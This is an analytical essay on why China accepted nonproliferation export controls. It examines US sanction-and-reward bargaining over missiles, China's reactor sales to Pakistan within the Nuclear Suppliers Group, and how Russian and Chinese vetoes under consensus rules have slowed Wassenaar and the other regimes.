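The bargaining began in 1987 over China's exports of Silkworm missiles to Iran, which Washington saw as a direct threat to its navy. China agreed to stop the exports. When its foreign minister came to the United States in March 1988 to settle the dispute, American officials confronted him over another sale, of DF-3 missiles to Saudi Arabia. That sale reportedly earned a company owned by the Chinese military close to $3 billion for missiles the military was about to retire. It also helped persuade Saudi Arabia to switch diplomatic recognition from Taiwan to Beijing in 1990. In September 1988 Deng Xiaoping told the American defence secretary, Frank Carlucci, that China would show restraint, but he named no country or type of missile. On the same visit Carlucci told Deng that Washington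 was ready to let Chinese rockets launch American satellites.

The United States stopped approving satellite exports to China after the Tiananmen crackdown of June 1989. That December, after a secret American visit, China's foreign ministry said it had no plans to sell medium-range missiles to the Middle East, and President George H. W. Bush granted a waiver for three satellites. Australia had also lobbied for their launch, so the waiver was only partly a reward for China's statement.

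Three later exchanges produced the pledges on which most of the argument for pressure rests:

| China's pledge | American step before it | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| February 1992: to follow the MTCR's guidelines and parameters | Sanctions in June 1991 over M-11 missile technology for Pakistan | The United States lifted the sanctions that month, then imposed new ones in August 1993 |
| October 1994: not to export any missile inherently capable of reaching the MTCR's threshold | Sanctions in August 1993 over M-11 equipment for Pakistan | The United States lifted the sanctions |
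| November 2000: not to help any country develop such missiles, and to publish a control list | A finding that Chinese companies had helped Pakistan and Iran | The United States waived sanctions, then imposed new ones in September 2001; China published the list in August 2002 |

Pressure worked in the first exchange, but its results disappointed Washington. Bush announced sanctions against two Chinese aerospace companies in May 1991 and blocked exports of satellites and fast computers. Before the sanctions took effect, an American envoy offered to drop them if China adopted the MTCR's rules, but China refused. It agreed in November, in the last hours of Secretary of State James Baker's visit to Beijing.

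The sanctions had not grown harsher between the refusal and the agreement. In November, China gained the visit itself, the first public one by a senior American official since Tiananmen. Medeiros thinks Deng and his foreign minister, Qian Qichen, needed a success with Washington to show conservative rivals that reopening to the West would benefit China. If Medeiros is right, pressure succeeded because it coincided with something Chinese leaders already wanted.

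China also conceded as little as it could. Its negotiators insisted on saying that China "intends to observe" the guidelines rather than "will observe" them, and after the talks the foreign ministry said only that China "may consider" doing so. American officials demanded the promise in writing, and Bush had to ask Premier Li Peng for the letter in person. Baker told Congress that the pledge covered the M-11, the missile that had caused the sanctions, but he told Medeiros in a 1998 interview that the two sides had never agreed on that.

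The 1994 pledge closed this gap by settling how to measure a missile's range, and the pledge of 2000 added a published list. Each promise was more exact than the last, as one would expect if pressure was working. But the United States had to keep bringing up Chinese sales of much the same goods to the same customers, which suggests that China was trading its promises one at a time for something in return.

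China's export control list of August 2002 fits neither reading neatly. In return for its pledge in 2000, China had won talks on a new quota for satellite launches, but, as Zaborsky points out, the sanctions of September 2001 ended the prospect of a new quota. China still published the list eleven months later, perhaps because it hoped to revive the deal, or perhaps because its leaders by then wanted the list for their own reasons.

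Medeiros found that repeated bargaining also led Chinese officials to regard many of their commitments as political promises to Washington, which they could withdraw if relations soured. American plans for missile defence led China to go back on some of these commitments and to lose interest in new arms control agreements.

### Trade and hard bargaining

A simpler explanation is that China accepted controls to get technology and markets. Hu Weixing, one of the scholars whose work Medeiros reviews, argued that China's nuclear industry pressed for better export controls because it wanted foreign reactors. Medeiros objects that after China joined the IAEA and the NPT, the same companies went on pursuing deals with Iran, Algeria and Pakistan. The desire for trade gave the industry a reason to support controls, so that it could buy from the West, but also a reason to keep selling to countries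 that worried the West.

Srivastava's "bargain-embedded approach" explained China's behaviour by both trade and pressure. He argued in 2005 that China's compliance had been legalistic, narrow and mostly tactical. China agreed to build more reactors in Pakistan while its application to the NSG was pending, and its companies went on supplying Iran's missile programme while the MTCR was considering China's application. In December 2004 the United States again imposed sanctions on NORINCO. The company offered to set up an internal compliance programme if Washington lifted them, but Washington refused. Srivastava thought a company that had accepted the rules would have stopped the sales without asking for anything in return.

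The example is informative about NORINCO, but it is weak evidence of what the Chinese government believed, because the company was trying to escape a penalty. Srivastava thought China was capable of more than bargaining. He suggested that the European Union make better enforcement an unofficial condition for lifting its arms embargo on China, but he also hoped that China would come to see controls as good for its own high-technology industries.

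Kastner, Pearson and Rector (2016), in *Invest, Hold Up, or Accept?*, offer a general theory of when China bargains in this way. They set aside both China's character and any change in its beliefs, and ask two questions about each issue. One is how well China would do without the regime, which they call its outside options. The other is whether the regime can work without China. Their answers give three strategies:

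- If China would do badly without the regime, it invests, meaning that it contributes to building and running it.
- If China has good outside options and the regime can manage without it, it accepts the arrangement and leaves the work to others.
- If China has good outside options and the regime needs it, it holds up the regime, threatening to withhold support until it wins concessions.

They test the theory on North Korea's nuclear programme and on the regulation of international finance. Their 2018 book, *China's Strategic Multilateralism*, classes China's general approach to nonproliferation as acceptance, with selective investment over North Korea. That exception makes sense because China borders North Korea and could hardly escape the effects of a war there.

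### Image, learning and fear of proliferation

*Social States* (Johnston, 2007) starts from cases that trade and sanctions explain badly. Between 1980 and 2000, China took part in several security bodies that, according to a review by Ambrosetti, gave it no gain in relative power and exposed it to new constraints. For example, China signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, after carrying out far fewer tests than the United States.

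Johnston looks for the answer in three processes that can affect diplomats who attend such bodies. The first is mimicking, in which newcomers may copy other delegations' procedures because they do not yet know how to behave. The second is social influence, in which a government cooperates to win approval or avoid looking isolated, without changing its beliefs. Officials change their minds only in the third process, persuasion. He concludes that this kind of contact led Chinese officials to accept commitments that limited China itself.

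Johnston's evidence is hard to check. Olson (2012), in *Challenging the Predominant Modes of Thought*, notes that he relied largely on anonymous interviews with Chinese, American and Canadian officials between 1996 and 2001, and that Chinese secrecy makes it difficult to show that social contact caused the change. China also refused to sign the Ottawa Treaty banning landmines, even though the treaty's supporters could offer plenty of approval. Johnston's findings are also harder to apply to export controls because none of the four bodies he studied is an export control regime. If he is right about those bodies, though, keeping China out of a club also keeps Chinese officials away from the people most likely to influence them.

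Medeiros found some of this learning in export controls as well. In the late 1980s, China's main foreign affairs journals published almost nothing on missile proliferation, and even the aerospace industry's daily newspaper did not discuss it. After American sanctions, several aerospace organisations began to study the MTCR, and their expertise later helped the government write its regulations. He thought China's community of specialists had grown mainly out of the country's participation in multilateral arms control, and that American pressure and exchanges had also contributed. Learning is therefore partly a result of pressure, so evidence for one does not count against the other.

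The Chinese scholar Zhao puts more weight on China's wish to look responsible as its power grew. China also needed a peaceful region in which to develop its economy. Zhao traces the change through official papers, including the government's first white paper on nonproliferation, published in 2003. He accepts that such declarations prove little until actions bear them out. One action that fits them came in 2002, when China became the first of the five recognised nuclear-weapon states to complete its domestic procedures for the IAEA's Additional Protocol, though it had no obvious commercial reason to be first.

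Any claim that China's beliefs changed also depends on what it believed at first, and accounts differ on that. Zhao cites an earlier study in which Zhu, a Chinese scholar, argues that China accepted the principle of nonproliferation from 1959 and objected only to the regime built around it. Einhorn told Congress that China openly favoured the spread of nuclear weapons in the 1960s. If Zhu is right, China had less to learn than American accounts suggest.

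The last explanation is fear. Medeiros attributes China's decision to join the NPT partly to a new view of the treaty's value for its own security. China's concern about chemical weapons was much older, because Japan had used them against Chinese troops in the 1930s and 1940s. Meier and Staack (2022), in *Engaging China on Multilateral Arms Control*, add that China wants to prevent instability in regions where it has strong economic ties. They also note that talks on Iran and North Korea gave China equal standing with other major powers, so fear and status are hard to separate here too.

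Fear has not affected every Chinese decision. China shared nuclear weapons information with Pakistan, which it saw as a counterweight to India. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists argues that Beijing still does not fully grasp how a weaker nonproliferation regime would harm its own security.

### How the explanations fare in each regime

If one cause had driven China's policy throughout, it should account for the differences between the four regimes. Each explanation leads to a different set of expectations:

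| Explanation | NSG | MTCR | Australia Group | Wassenaar Arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Material gain | Join while American reactor sales depend on it | Join while satellite launches are on offer | Little reason to join | Strongest reason to join |
| American pressure | Take the steps Washington demands | Change most, after the most sanctions | Tighten controls after complaints about sales to Iran | Change least |
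| Image | Join | Join | Join | Join |
| Learning | Join after years in the IAEA and the Zangger Committee | Change little | Join after years of chemical weapons talks | Change little |
| Fear of proliferation | Accept strict controls | Resist | Accept strict controls | Take little interest |
| **What China did** | Joined in 2004 | Made pledges, refused a deal in 1998, applied in 2004 | Copied the lists from outside | Held talks and copied part of the lists |

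Trade explains China's choices least well in the case of the MTCR. China turned down the American offer of 1998, which included satellite launches, and then applied in 2004, when Congress had in effect closed the launch market. Trade can still explain why China made no confirmed application to Wassenaar, if what matters is the extra trade that a seat would bring. Wassenaar covers more valuable technology than any other regime, but around 2000 its members were selling China chip-making equipment even though it was not a member.

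The United States pushed hardest on missiles, but Medeiros found the least change there by 2001. It pushed less on nuclear exports and got more change. He attributes the difference to conditions inside China, where leaders had accepted the rule against spreading nuclear weapons and the nuclear industry was small and centralised enough to control. That is convincing, but it means that those conditions, rather than the amount of pressure, account for the contrast between the two regimes. Pressure is a better explanation for chemicals, where American complaints about sales to Iran preceded wider Chinese controls. It is also consistent with Wassenaar, where Washington offered training courses rather than applying much pressure, and China copied the least.

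Concern for image would lead China to want to join every club, so it cannot by itself explain why China treated them differently. A narrower version, that China applies where it expects to be welcome and stops raising membership after a refusal, better fits its application to the NSG, which had courted it for years, and its silence about the MTCR since being refused. But a government thinking mainly of its reputation would hardly have announced another reactor for Pakistan just before the NSG admitted it.

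If learning leads to membership, the Australia Group should have been the easiest club for China to accept, because Chinese diplomats had taken part in the chemical weapons negotiations since the early 1980s. But in 2000 Sha Zukang, then China's chief arms control official, attacked the group, arguing that it ran a second system of export controls beside the Chemical Weapons Convention, which caused disputes in normal trade and weakened the treaty's authority. Years of negotiation had given Chinese officials a good argument against the club. By contrast, China's missile list was virtually identical to the MTCR's by 2005, although its experts had never accepted the reasoning behind it.

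Fear of proliferation comes closest to predicting the order in which China accepted controls. China made its firmest commitments on nuclear and chemical weapons, bargained over missiles, and showed least interest in controlling ordinary industrial technology. Its dealings with Pakistan are the main exception, and suggest that Chinese leaders cared as much about who received a weapon as about its spread. Fear of proliferation also does not explain why China wanted to join the clubs, since a government can restrict its own exports without being a member.

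The theory of Kastner and colleagues fits the missile disputes of the 1990s well. China earned money from missile sales and was one of the few countries willing to sell complete ballistic missiles. No regime could stop the trade without it, so it could demand something in return for restraint. The theory explains 2004 less well, because China asked to join the MTCR and corrected its control list before it had received anything. The theory also covers only what China will contribute, not whether the members will let it in.

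No single explanation accounts for China's behavior toward all four regimes. Pressure best explains the missile pledges, and trade best explains the nuclear steps of 1996 to 1998. China's acceptance of the underlying rule, whether from fear or learning, best explains why it went furthest on nuclear exports. The 2004 applications are the hardest to explain. Status seems the most likely motive, but mainly because the other explanations fit the timing poorly, which is a weak reason for confidence.

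### What would settle the question

Four regimes are too few to separate the effects of five causes, especially when the causes often acted together. The cases also aren't independent, because the same ministries handled all four regimes in the same years, and the MTCR's refusal to admit China probably discouraged it from applying to Wassenaar. A comparison this small can rule out a single motive as the whole explanation, but it cannot show how much each motive mattered.

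The choice of cases adds a bias. Medeiros picked nuclear and missile exports partly because American policy had concentrated on them, so he had few examples of what China did without American pressure. He set biological weapons aside and treated chemical ones only briefly. He also acknowledged that some decisions probably had several sufficient causes, that interviewees can be self-serving, and that the records needed to measure American pressure were still classified. Public sources are also biased towards pressure as an explanation, because Washington announces its sanctions while Beijing keeps its internal debates secret.

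These works also mostly cover an earlier period, and an explanation that was right for 1992 or 2004 may not hold for decisions Chinese leaders make now. Guangyu Qiao-Franco and Rogier Creemers, in a study published by the Dutch research network China Kennisnetwerk (2026), find that China built its present export controls mainly for deterrence and coercion in economic conflict.

The most useful evidence would be the Chinese foreign ministry's files on the two applications of 2004, along with the advice given at the time by the military and the nuclear and aerospace industries. The case for trade would be much stronger if those papers focus on reactors and satellite launches, and weaker if they discuss a nuclear-armed neighbourhood or China's standing among the great powers. The drafting record of the 2002 missile list would show whether officials were carrying out the promise of 2000 or had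 begun the work before it. The American copies of the February 1992 letter and notes of the talks around it would show what China promised. Interviews with the officials who compared China's missile list with the MTCR's in 2004 could help most, if researchers also spoke to people in the companies that stood to lose sales.

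## Whether membership changed China's nuclear exports

When China joined the NSG in 2004, it accepted a rule it had avoided nine years earlier, which requires most buyers to have full-scope safeguards. In practice the rule excludes very few countries, chiefly India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan, the four nuclear-armed states outside the NPT. China was already supplying Pakistan, so its later sales there are the best test of whether membership changed its conduct.

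### Seven reactors for Pakistan

China has contracted to build seven power reactors in Pakistan, two before it joined the NSG and five since. The dates and capacities below come from World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in Pakistan* (2025), the Pakistan Atomic Energy Commission (PAEC), and World Nuclear News' *Dome installed at Pakistan's Chashma unit 5* (2026).

| Reactor | Capacity (megawatts) | Main contract | Began operating |
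|---|---|---|---|
| Chashma 1 | 325 | 1990 | 2000 |
| Chashma 2 | 325 | 2000 | 2011 |
| Chashma 3 | 340 | June 2010 | 2016 |
| Chashma 4 | 340 | June 2010 | 2017 |
| Karachi 2 | 1,100 | August 2013 | May 2021 |
| Karachi 3 | 1,100 | August 2013 | April 2022 |
| Chashma 5 | 1,200 | June 2023 | Due September 2030 |

The five later reactors have more than six times the capacity of the first two. In November 2026 builders lifted the inner dome onto Chashma 5, ahead of schedule. The six reactors already running produce about 17 per cent of Pakistan's electricity.

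Other sources date the first two deals differently. NTI traces Chashma 1 to a 1991 agreement, and the South China Morning Post's *The great wall against nuclear weapons*, published just after the NSG admitted China, says the two governments had only recently signed the agreement for Chashma 2. All these dates fall before China's entry, so the differences do not affect whether the two reactors were exempt.

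China also financed much of the later construction. It agreed to lend 82 per cent of the $1.9 billion cost of Chashma 3 and 4, and to provide 85 per cent of the $4.8 billion for Chashma 5. Pakistani officials cited by NTI said the expansion would have been impossible without such generous terms. China was supporting an ally as well as selling reactors, which made these exports harder for a club of suppliers to stop.

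### How far the exemption stretched

The NSG's grandfather clause covers earlier agreements as well as contracts. A contract for one reactor ends when the builder has met its obligations, but a cooperation agreement between governments may run indefinitely, as the one between China and Pakistan does, according to IDSA, an Indian research institute. If the clause covers every sale under such an agreement, the exemption never expires.

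Tom Lantos warned at a House Committee on International Relations hearing in May 2004 that China might later justify more sales to Pakistan as "follow on contracts". He wanted the exact scope of the Chashma 2 deal in writing before the NSG admitted China. John Wolf replied to similar questions that Washington had asked for full information about any project China wanted to exempt, but he knew of no answer. He had not seen the contract and was not aware that anyone had asked for it.

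When China joined the NSG, it seems to have told members that it had no intention of selling Pakistan power reactors beyond Chashma 1 and 2, and to have listed the goods it still had to deliver. Hibbs (2011), in *Moving Forward on China, Pakistan, and the NSG*, cites the recollections of people who were present, and NTI gives the same account. The NSG meets in private, so the claim depends largely on participants' memories.

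In September 2010 China's foreign ministry said that Chashma 3 and 4 were based on a 2003 contract, according to The Express Tribune's *Atomic body should address China-Pakistan deal* (2010). Some Pakistanis traced them to a 1986 nuclear cooperation agreement, as The Diplomat's *China, Pakistan and Nuclear Non-Proliferation* (2015) reports. If China had already contracted to build these two reactors in 2003, it had every reason to include them when it told the NSG about its existing commitments. The claim is weaker still for the Karachi reactors, which use a new, larger design that China had never exported before, so only the broadest reading of the old cooperation agreement could cover them.

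Other members objected, but mostly in private and without a common position. At the NSG's 2010 meeting in Christchurch, New Zealand, the United States and several others asked China to explain its plans. Chinese officials gave only vague assurances that all exports would follow the guidelines. The group's public statement mentioned "briefings on developments concerning non-NSG States", and diplomats told The Hindu that this meant the Pakistani reactors. A State Department spokesman said afterwards that the sale would need the group's agreement, and the British government said it was too early for a civil nuclear deal with Pakistan, according to Global Issues' *White House Low-Key on China-Pakistan Nuke Deal* (2010).

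When members asked again in 2011, China answered that the old agreement covered Chashma 3 and 4, and "that is as far as they feel they need to go", according to a diplomat quoted in The Express Tribune's *West queries China over Pakistan nuclear ties*. NDTV (2012) reported that Western governments raised the matter a third time in Seattle in 2012 and that China rebuffed them. In 2013 China agreed to build the reactors at Karachi. Most NSG members considered this expanding trade inconsistent with China's commitments, according to *China Provides Nuclear Reactors to Pakistan* (Hibbs, 2013). The United States still accepts only the first two reactors as exempt.

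As Wolf had expected in 2004, other members put pressure on China. They did so at three annual meetings in a row, but China built the reactors anyway. The guidelines are voluntary, so the other members could do little more than complain or ask China to leave. Hibbs (2010), in *The Breach*, thought expulsion would make things worse, because China would then be free to ignore other suppliers. He wanted members to demand something in return for the sale, such as progress towards a treaty, which Pakistan was blocking, to end the production of material for nuclear weapons.

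### India's exemption and China's defence

In 2008 the United States persuaded the NSG to exempt India from the rule on full-scope safeguards. India, like Pakistan, had nuclear weapons and had never joined the NPT. China was among the members that voiced misgivings, and it could have blocked the exemption, but it gave way. It told the group that it favoured "non-discrimination", which implied similar treatment for Pakistan. By mid-2010 American, French, Japanese and Russian companies were preparing to sell nuclear equipment to India.

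China has formally defended its sales as covered by earlier deals, but the Indian case gives it a better political argument. The members had set aside their central rule for one nuclear-armed country because a powerful member wanted to trade with it, so they were poorly placed to insist on the rule for another. Hibbs thought China could reasonably expect the United States to return the favour, since Washington had changed the rules first.

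He also believed that India's exemption influenced China. By his account, Pakistan asked for Chashma 3 and 4 after 2004, and China held back until other suppliers were about to enter the Indian market. If so, membership restrained China for about four years. But according to Srivastava, Pakistani officials were already saying in April 2005 that China wanted to build more reactors. Pakistan also announced its plans for Chashma 3 and 4 in June 2008, before the NSG exempted India. The exemption probably made the sale easier to defend, but China already wanted to sell the reactors.

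Critics of the sales reply that India's supporters asked the NSG for a waiver and got one. Washington and other governments said that China should at least seek a similar waiver for Pakistan, but China went ahead without one. A request might well have failed, since any member could have refused it. But by deciding for itself when the rule applied, China did not accept the rule in the way the other members did.

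They also say that India had earned different treatment. Srivastava wrote in 2005, when the United States and India first announced their deal, that Washington should justify it by India's strong nonproliferation record and its promise to separate civilian reactors from its weapons complex. Pakistan had a much worse record. A network run by Abdul Qadeer Khan, who led its uranium enrichment work, had supplied centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. This reply is partly convincing, but India's concessions were limited. Hibbs thought the NSG had missed an opportunity by not requiring India to sign the nuclear test ban treaty. The procedural objection is harder to answer, because it does not depend on which country deserved more trust.

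### Safeguards and the end of secret assistance

The reactors in Pakistan are very different from China's earlier nuclear assistance. All six that are running are under IAEA safeguards, so inspectors can check that nobody diverts their fuel to weapons. The IAEA's board unanimously approved safeguards for Chashma 5 in March 2026, according to Dawn's *IAEA’s board of governors unanimously approves safeguards for Chashma nuclear power plant* (2026). On Wolf's reading, the sales also do not violate the NPT, because the treaty, unlike the NSG, does not require full-scope safeguards as a condition of supply.

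These safeguards cover only the Chinese-built reactors and their fuel. Pakistan makes plutonium for its weapons in four other reactors, at Khushab, which inspectors cannot visit. Wolf also worried that the Chashma project would bring Chinese and Pakistani scientists together, and said China would have to make sure no sensitive information passed between them. But Chashma 1 was under safeguards too, so China was already selling Pakistan reactors on these terms before it joined the NSG.

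The end of unsafeguarded assistance was a much larger change. Congressional Research Service's *China* (2026) cites a 1983 American intelligence estimate that found China had been exporting nuclear materials without safeguards since 1981, mainly to earn foreign currency. In the mid-1980s China also gave Pakistan the design of a 25-kiloton nuclear warhead, according to Srivastava. American government reports now say that the Chinese government has ended its direct involvement in nuclear proliferation, but they date the main reduction to the 1990s, years before China applied to join. Some help from China has continued. In March 2025 the US Commerce Department restricted exports to a company based in China for contributing to Pakistan's unsafeguarded nuclear activities.

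Inside the NSG, China has mostly behaved like an ordinary member. SIPRI reports that it takes an active part in revising the group's lists and guidelines. In 2011 the members agreed to tighten their rules on selling enrichment and reprocessing technology, which can be used to make bomb material. President Bush's proposal to restrict such sales had failed at the meeting that admitted China. The group decides by consensus, so the 2011 change needed China's agreement. China gave it at the same meeting where it refused to reconsider its exception for the Chashma 3 and 4 reactors in Pakistan.

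### The selection problem

It is hard to tell whether joining an export control regime changes a country's behaviour. Governments tend to join when they already mean to follow most of the rules, and existing members try to admit only those that will. A new member that follows the rules may therefore have done so even if it hadn't joined.

China's entry into the NSG fits this pattern closely. China chose not to join in 1995, when the group's rules would have interfered with Chashma 1. By 1998 it had copied the group's control lists. When it joined, it had to change little except its dealings with Pakistan.

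One way around the problem is to look for changes that came with membership rather than before it. The clearest is the rule on full-scope safeguards, which China added to its export regulations in 2006. The pause before Chashma 3 and 4 would be a second, if Hibbs is right about the reason for it. The pause has another possible explanation, at least for larger reactors, because in 2007 China postponed work on the only 1,000-megawatt design it could have exported. Pakistan had tentative plans for two Chinese units of that size at Karachi.

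Membership may also have prevented sales that nobody proposed in public. Hibbs suggested in 2010 that if China were outside the NSG, it might one day export reprocessing technology without restraint. This is plausible, but when a sale never happens, there is little evidence of whether membership prevented it.

### Nuclear and missile exports compared

China never got a seat in the MTCR, so its missile exports offer a rough comparison with its nuclear exports. Since 2004, its record has looked better on nuclear exports than on missile exports. The State Department reported that in 2018 Chinese companies and individuals were still supplying MTCR-controlled items to missile programmes in Iran, North Korea, Syria and Pakistan. In April 2026 the department described entities in China as Iran's main source for a range of ballistic missile equipment and technology. Of the eight recent American penalties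 that the Congressional Research Service lists, seven concerned missiles and one concerned nuclear work.

This difference predates China's NSG membership. Wolf told the House committee in May 2004, when China belonged to neither regime, that the "vast majority" of sanctions cases involved missiles and chemicals. He thought China had done a better job of enforcing its nuclear controls. If the nuclear record was better both before and after China joined, membership cannot be the main reason for the gap.

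Nuclear and missile exports also differ in ways unrelated to membership. The NPT binds China on nuclear exports, and no comparable treaty covers missiles. China's nuclear industry was also easier to control than its missile trade, since many companies can supply a missile programme with motors, metals or electronics. The number of penalties is a poor measure of the trade, because it depends on what American intelligence finds and what the US government chooses to punish.

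Membership was neither necessary nor sufficient for China to restrain its exports. The Chinese government stopped selling complete missiles even though China was not in the MTCR, but China kept selling reactors to Pakistan as a member of the NSG. We cannot tell from this comparison whether the trade in missile parts would have shrunk if the MTCR had admitted China in 2004. Vann Van Diepen, a former State Department official, said in 2017 that China had not devoted enough effort or resources to stopping such transfers, and that after 20 years this "becomes a choice". Membership might have brought Chinese officials more tips about illegal sales, but they would still have had to act on them.

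## Whether admitting rivals paralyses a club that decides by consensus

Membership did little to stop China's reactor sales to Pakistan, and a new member can also hinder the club it joins. When Henry Hyde asked in 2004 how China might do this in the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), John Wolf had little evidence to offer, but there is more now. China has opposed India's admission to the NSG since 2016, and Russia has vetoed new controls in three of the four regimes since it invaded Ukraine in February 2022.

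### How one objection stops a proposal

Each year, governments in the Wassenaar Arrangement propose changes to its control lists. Their experts discuss the proposals, and an annual plenary in Vienna, usually in early December, decides which to adopt. Kolja Brockmann of SIPRI counted 105 national proposals in 2022. If 41 of the 42 members want to control a new kind of quantum computer and one objects, the item stays off the list, and its supporters can try again in twelve months. The objecting government doesn't have to offer an alternative. It can block a candidate for membership in the same way.

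The consensus rule also protects the existing lists, because members must agree unanimously to delete an entry too. A hostile member can therefore block updates to a list but cannot remove entries on its own. The harm from blocked updates depends on the technology. A control on equipment for casting rocket propellant may stay useful for decades without revision, while a control on advanced chips may be out of date within a few years.

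### Russia's vetoes since 2022

SIPRI considers Russia's vetoes arguably the most significant problem the regimes face. In Wassenaar, they have kept several major proposals off the lists. The main technologies that the EU then added to its own list include quantum computers, equipment for making and testing semiconductors, and advanced computing chips, according to WorldECR's *EU moves to consolidate export control powers after Russia blocks multilateral agreements* (2025), an account of a European Parliament research briefing.

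Russia had a practical reason to object. When the United States, the EU and their partners restricted trade with Russia in 2022, they chose which goods to withhold partly from the regimes' control lists. A new Wassenaar entry could therefore become another item Russia could not buy. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, found that Russia values its seat for the international status it brings and as a way to ensure that the arrangement is not directed against it, according to WorldECR's *US, allies explore Russia's exclusion from Wassenaar export control regime* (2024). Russia also wants to be able to veto proposals that could harm its economic or security interests.

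China would have had a similar motive as a member of Wassenaar. It could have tried to keep extreme ultraviolet lithography machines off the list that later gave the Dutch government legal grounds to withhold one from SMIC. This hypothetical case is a better argument for keeping China out than most of those American officials gave in 2000.

Members meet in private and do not publish who objected to what, so accounts of Russia's vetoes come mainly from Western governments and researchers. Russia may not be the only cause of delay. At the end of 2022, Brockmann expected controls on quantum technology and additive manufacturing (industrial 3D printing) to take more time whatever happened in Ukraine. Members find it hard to define new technologies in terms that will not soon be obsolete. By September 2024, however, the US Commerce Department reported "broad technical agreement" among its partners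 on controls for both, so definitions were probably no longer the main obstacle.

Candidates for membership are also waiting. Montenegro began its bid to join Wassenaar about ten years ago. Its government says it meets all the conditions and that Russia has been obstructing the admission of new members for some time, according to The Geopost's *Russia prevents Montenegro from joining international agreement on arms export control* (2025). The Russian embassy did not respond to a request for comment. The European Commission has reported that one member, which it did not name, blocked Albania's accession. A military analyst said Serbia is also on the waiting list.

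But by the time of the invasion, Wassenaar had admitted nobody for more than four years, since India joined in 2017. The Australia Group, which Russia does not belong to, has admitted nobody since India in 2018. Russia's objections may explain why Montenegro is still waiting, but the regimes had largely stopped growing before the war.

### What the members still agreed

CSIS's *Wa Wa Wassenaar* argues that Russia's membership has made consensus on anything "virtually impossible". The results of the plenaries do not support so strong a claim:

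| Plenary | New controls | Other changes |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Certain electric motors for submarines; supersonic flight technology | Updated entries on high-performance computers, lasers and satellite-navigation jammers |
| 2024 | Sub-orbital spacecraft; technology for producing metal alloy powders used in advanced 3D printing | Clarified entries on directed energy weapons, submersible vehicles and semiconductor substrates |
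| 2025 | None announced | Revised entries on lasers, imaging sensors, seabed survey equipment and ceramic composites; removed certain temperature sensors and underwater vision systems |

The members also updated the lists in 2023, when India, which had joined six years earlier, chaired the plenary. Russia had to accept each of these changes, so it has been selective in what it blocks. In 2024, according to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2024 Outcomes* (2024), members agreed to control the technology for making metal powders. Controls on certain 3D-printing machines that use such powders had to go onto national lists instead.

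The regimes seem to be updating their control lists more slowly. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 8.9.2025 amending Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025) attributes the small number of changes in 2024 to Russia's behaviour, and the 2025 Wassenaar statement announced no new controls. Wassenaar's members were due to meet again in Vienna in December 2026 and had published no outcome by 5 December.

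Wassenaar's regular statements also make it look more harmonious than the MTCR and the NSG, the other two regimes that include Russia. Wassenaar's chair issues its statements, whereas the other two regimes need consensus for a public statement, and in 2022 both failed to agree on one. They still did some technical work that year. The NSG completed a scheduled review of its main explanatory document and aligned its controls on machines that can make rotors for uranium centrifuges. MTCR members agreed on a few clarifications to their list.

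The MTCR had an additional problem because Russia held its rotating chair when it invaded Ukraine. Most members stopped working with the Russian chair, who still made official visits to non-members, largely without them. The first was to Belarus on 2–3 March 2022, a week after Russian troops had entered Ukraine, partly from Belarusian territory. A rival that holds the chair can therefore represent the club abroad as well as veto its decisions.

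The Wassenaar lists remain useful to countries outside the arrangement. György Molnár, who heads the arrangement's secretariat, called them "a public good" in August 2026 and said that it holds regular talks with 45 non-members (Molnár (2026), in *General Debate Statement*). A government that copies the lists gets usable entries for tanks, lasers and machine tools, but not the entries that Russia has blocked.

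### China's objection to India

In the NSG, China has used the same rule to block a new member rather than a new item on the control list. James Pearson reported for Reuters that when the group met in Seoul in June 2016, the United States was pressing for India's admission and China led the opposition. Wang Qun, the head of the Chinese foreign ministry's arms control department, said that applicants had to be parties to the NPT, which India has never joined. He called this "a pillar, not something that China set". He also insisted that members decide on new admissions by consensus, and said they first had to settle how to deal with countries outside the treaty. The meeting did not formally discuss India's membership.

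China's criterion has some basis, since the NSG exists to limit the spread of nuclear weapons and opponents of India's bid thought that admitting India would undermine that effort. But China was also building reactors in Pakistan, another nuclear-armed state outside the NPT, so it applied the treaty more strictly to NSG membership than to its own nuclear exports.

Pakistan responded to India's application with one of its own. China's criterion, NPT membership, would exclude both countries, so China doesn't openly favour Pakistan, its ally. This does Pakistan little harm, because many members would have rejected its bid anyway over A. Q. Khan's smuggling network. The criterion also prevents India from entering first and using the consensus rule to keep Pakistan out indefinitely. By asking for a common approach to all countries outside the NPT, China tied the two bids together, so India's chances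 now depend partly on those of Pakistan, which has a much worse proliferation record.

India joined the MTCR in the same month as the Seoul meeting, and Wassenaar the following year. China had no vote in either. This suggests that China's seat in the NSG kept India out of that group, although opponents also had a weaker objection in the other two regimes because the NPT is less central to them. Russia, a member of all three, did not keep India out of the MTCR or Wassenaar.

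Friendly governments also use the consensus rule for their own purposes. Italy held up India's MTCR application until the two governments made a deal. A rival's objection may be harder to settle with a deal, because the rival may simply want to keep the candidate out. India, whose bid to join the NSG China opposed, was still outside that group ten years later.

The harm to the NSG itself has been limited. India already had most of the benefits of membership through its 2008 exemption, and the other members continued to revise the lists. SIPRI attributes the vetoes on new list items in the NSG to Russia and describes no comparable obstruction by China. No public evidence suggests that China has tried to stop the group's ordinary work, though the group meets in private.

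### Controls adopted outside the regime

A member of an export control regime can veto changes to the joint list, but other members can still control their own exports. Those that wanted the blocked controls have therefore adopted them separately and tried to make them match.

The United States set up a formal system for this on 6 September 2024 through *Commerce Control List Additions and Revisions* (2024), a rule from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security. The rule covers quantum computers, chip-making equipment, 3D-printing equipment and technology for a new generation of advanced transistors. The bureau gave most of these items their own series of code numbers to separate them from items that a regime has listed. Companies need a licence to export the items to any country, but the rule makes an exception for countries that have adopted equivalent controls. For exports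 to China, companies must apply for a licence, and officials start from a presumption of denial.

This gives other governments a reason to adopt the same controls, and it requires no vote that a member could veto. The United States decides which countries qualify, although it says it worked out the controls with its partners. American law still requires it to try to get these items added to the relevant regime's list.

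The EU had a harder legal problem because its governments, not the Commission, hold the seats in Wassenaar, and the Commission believed that, except for surveillance technology, it could add items to the common EU list only if a regime had agreed to them. So individual governments acted first. France, Spain, Italy, Germany, Finland, Sweden and the Netherlands are among those that adopted national lists, which may differ in wording and coverage, according to Hogan Lovells' *EU updates dual-use control list*.

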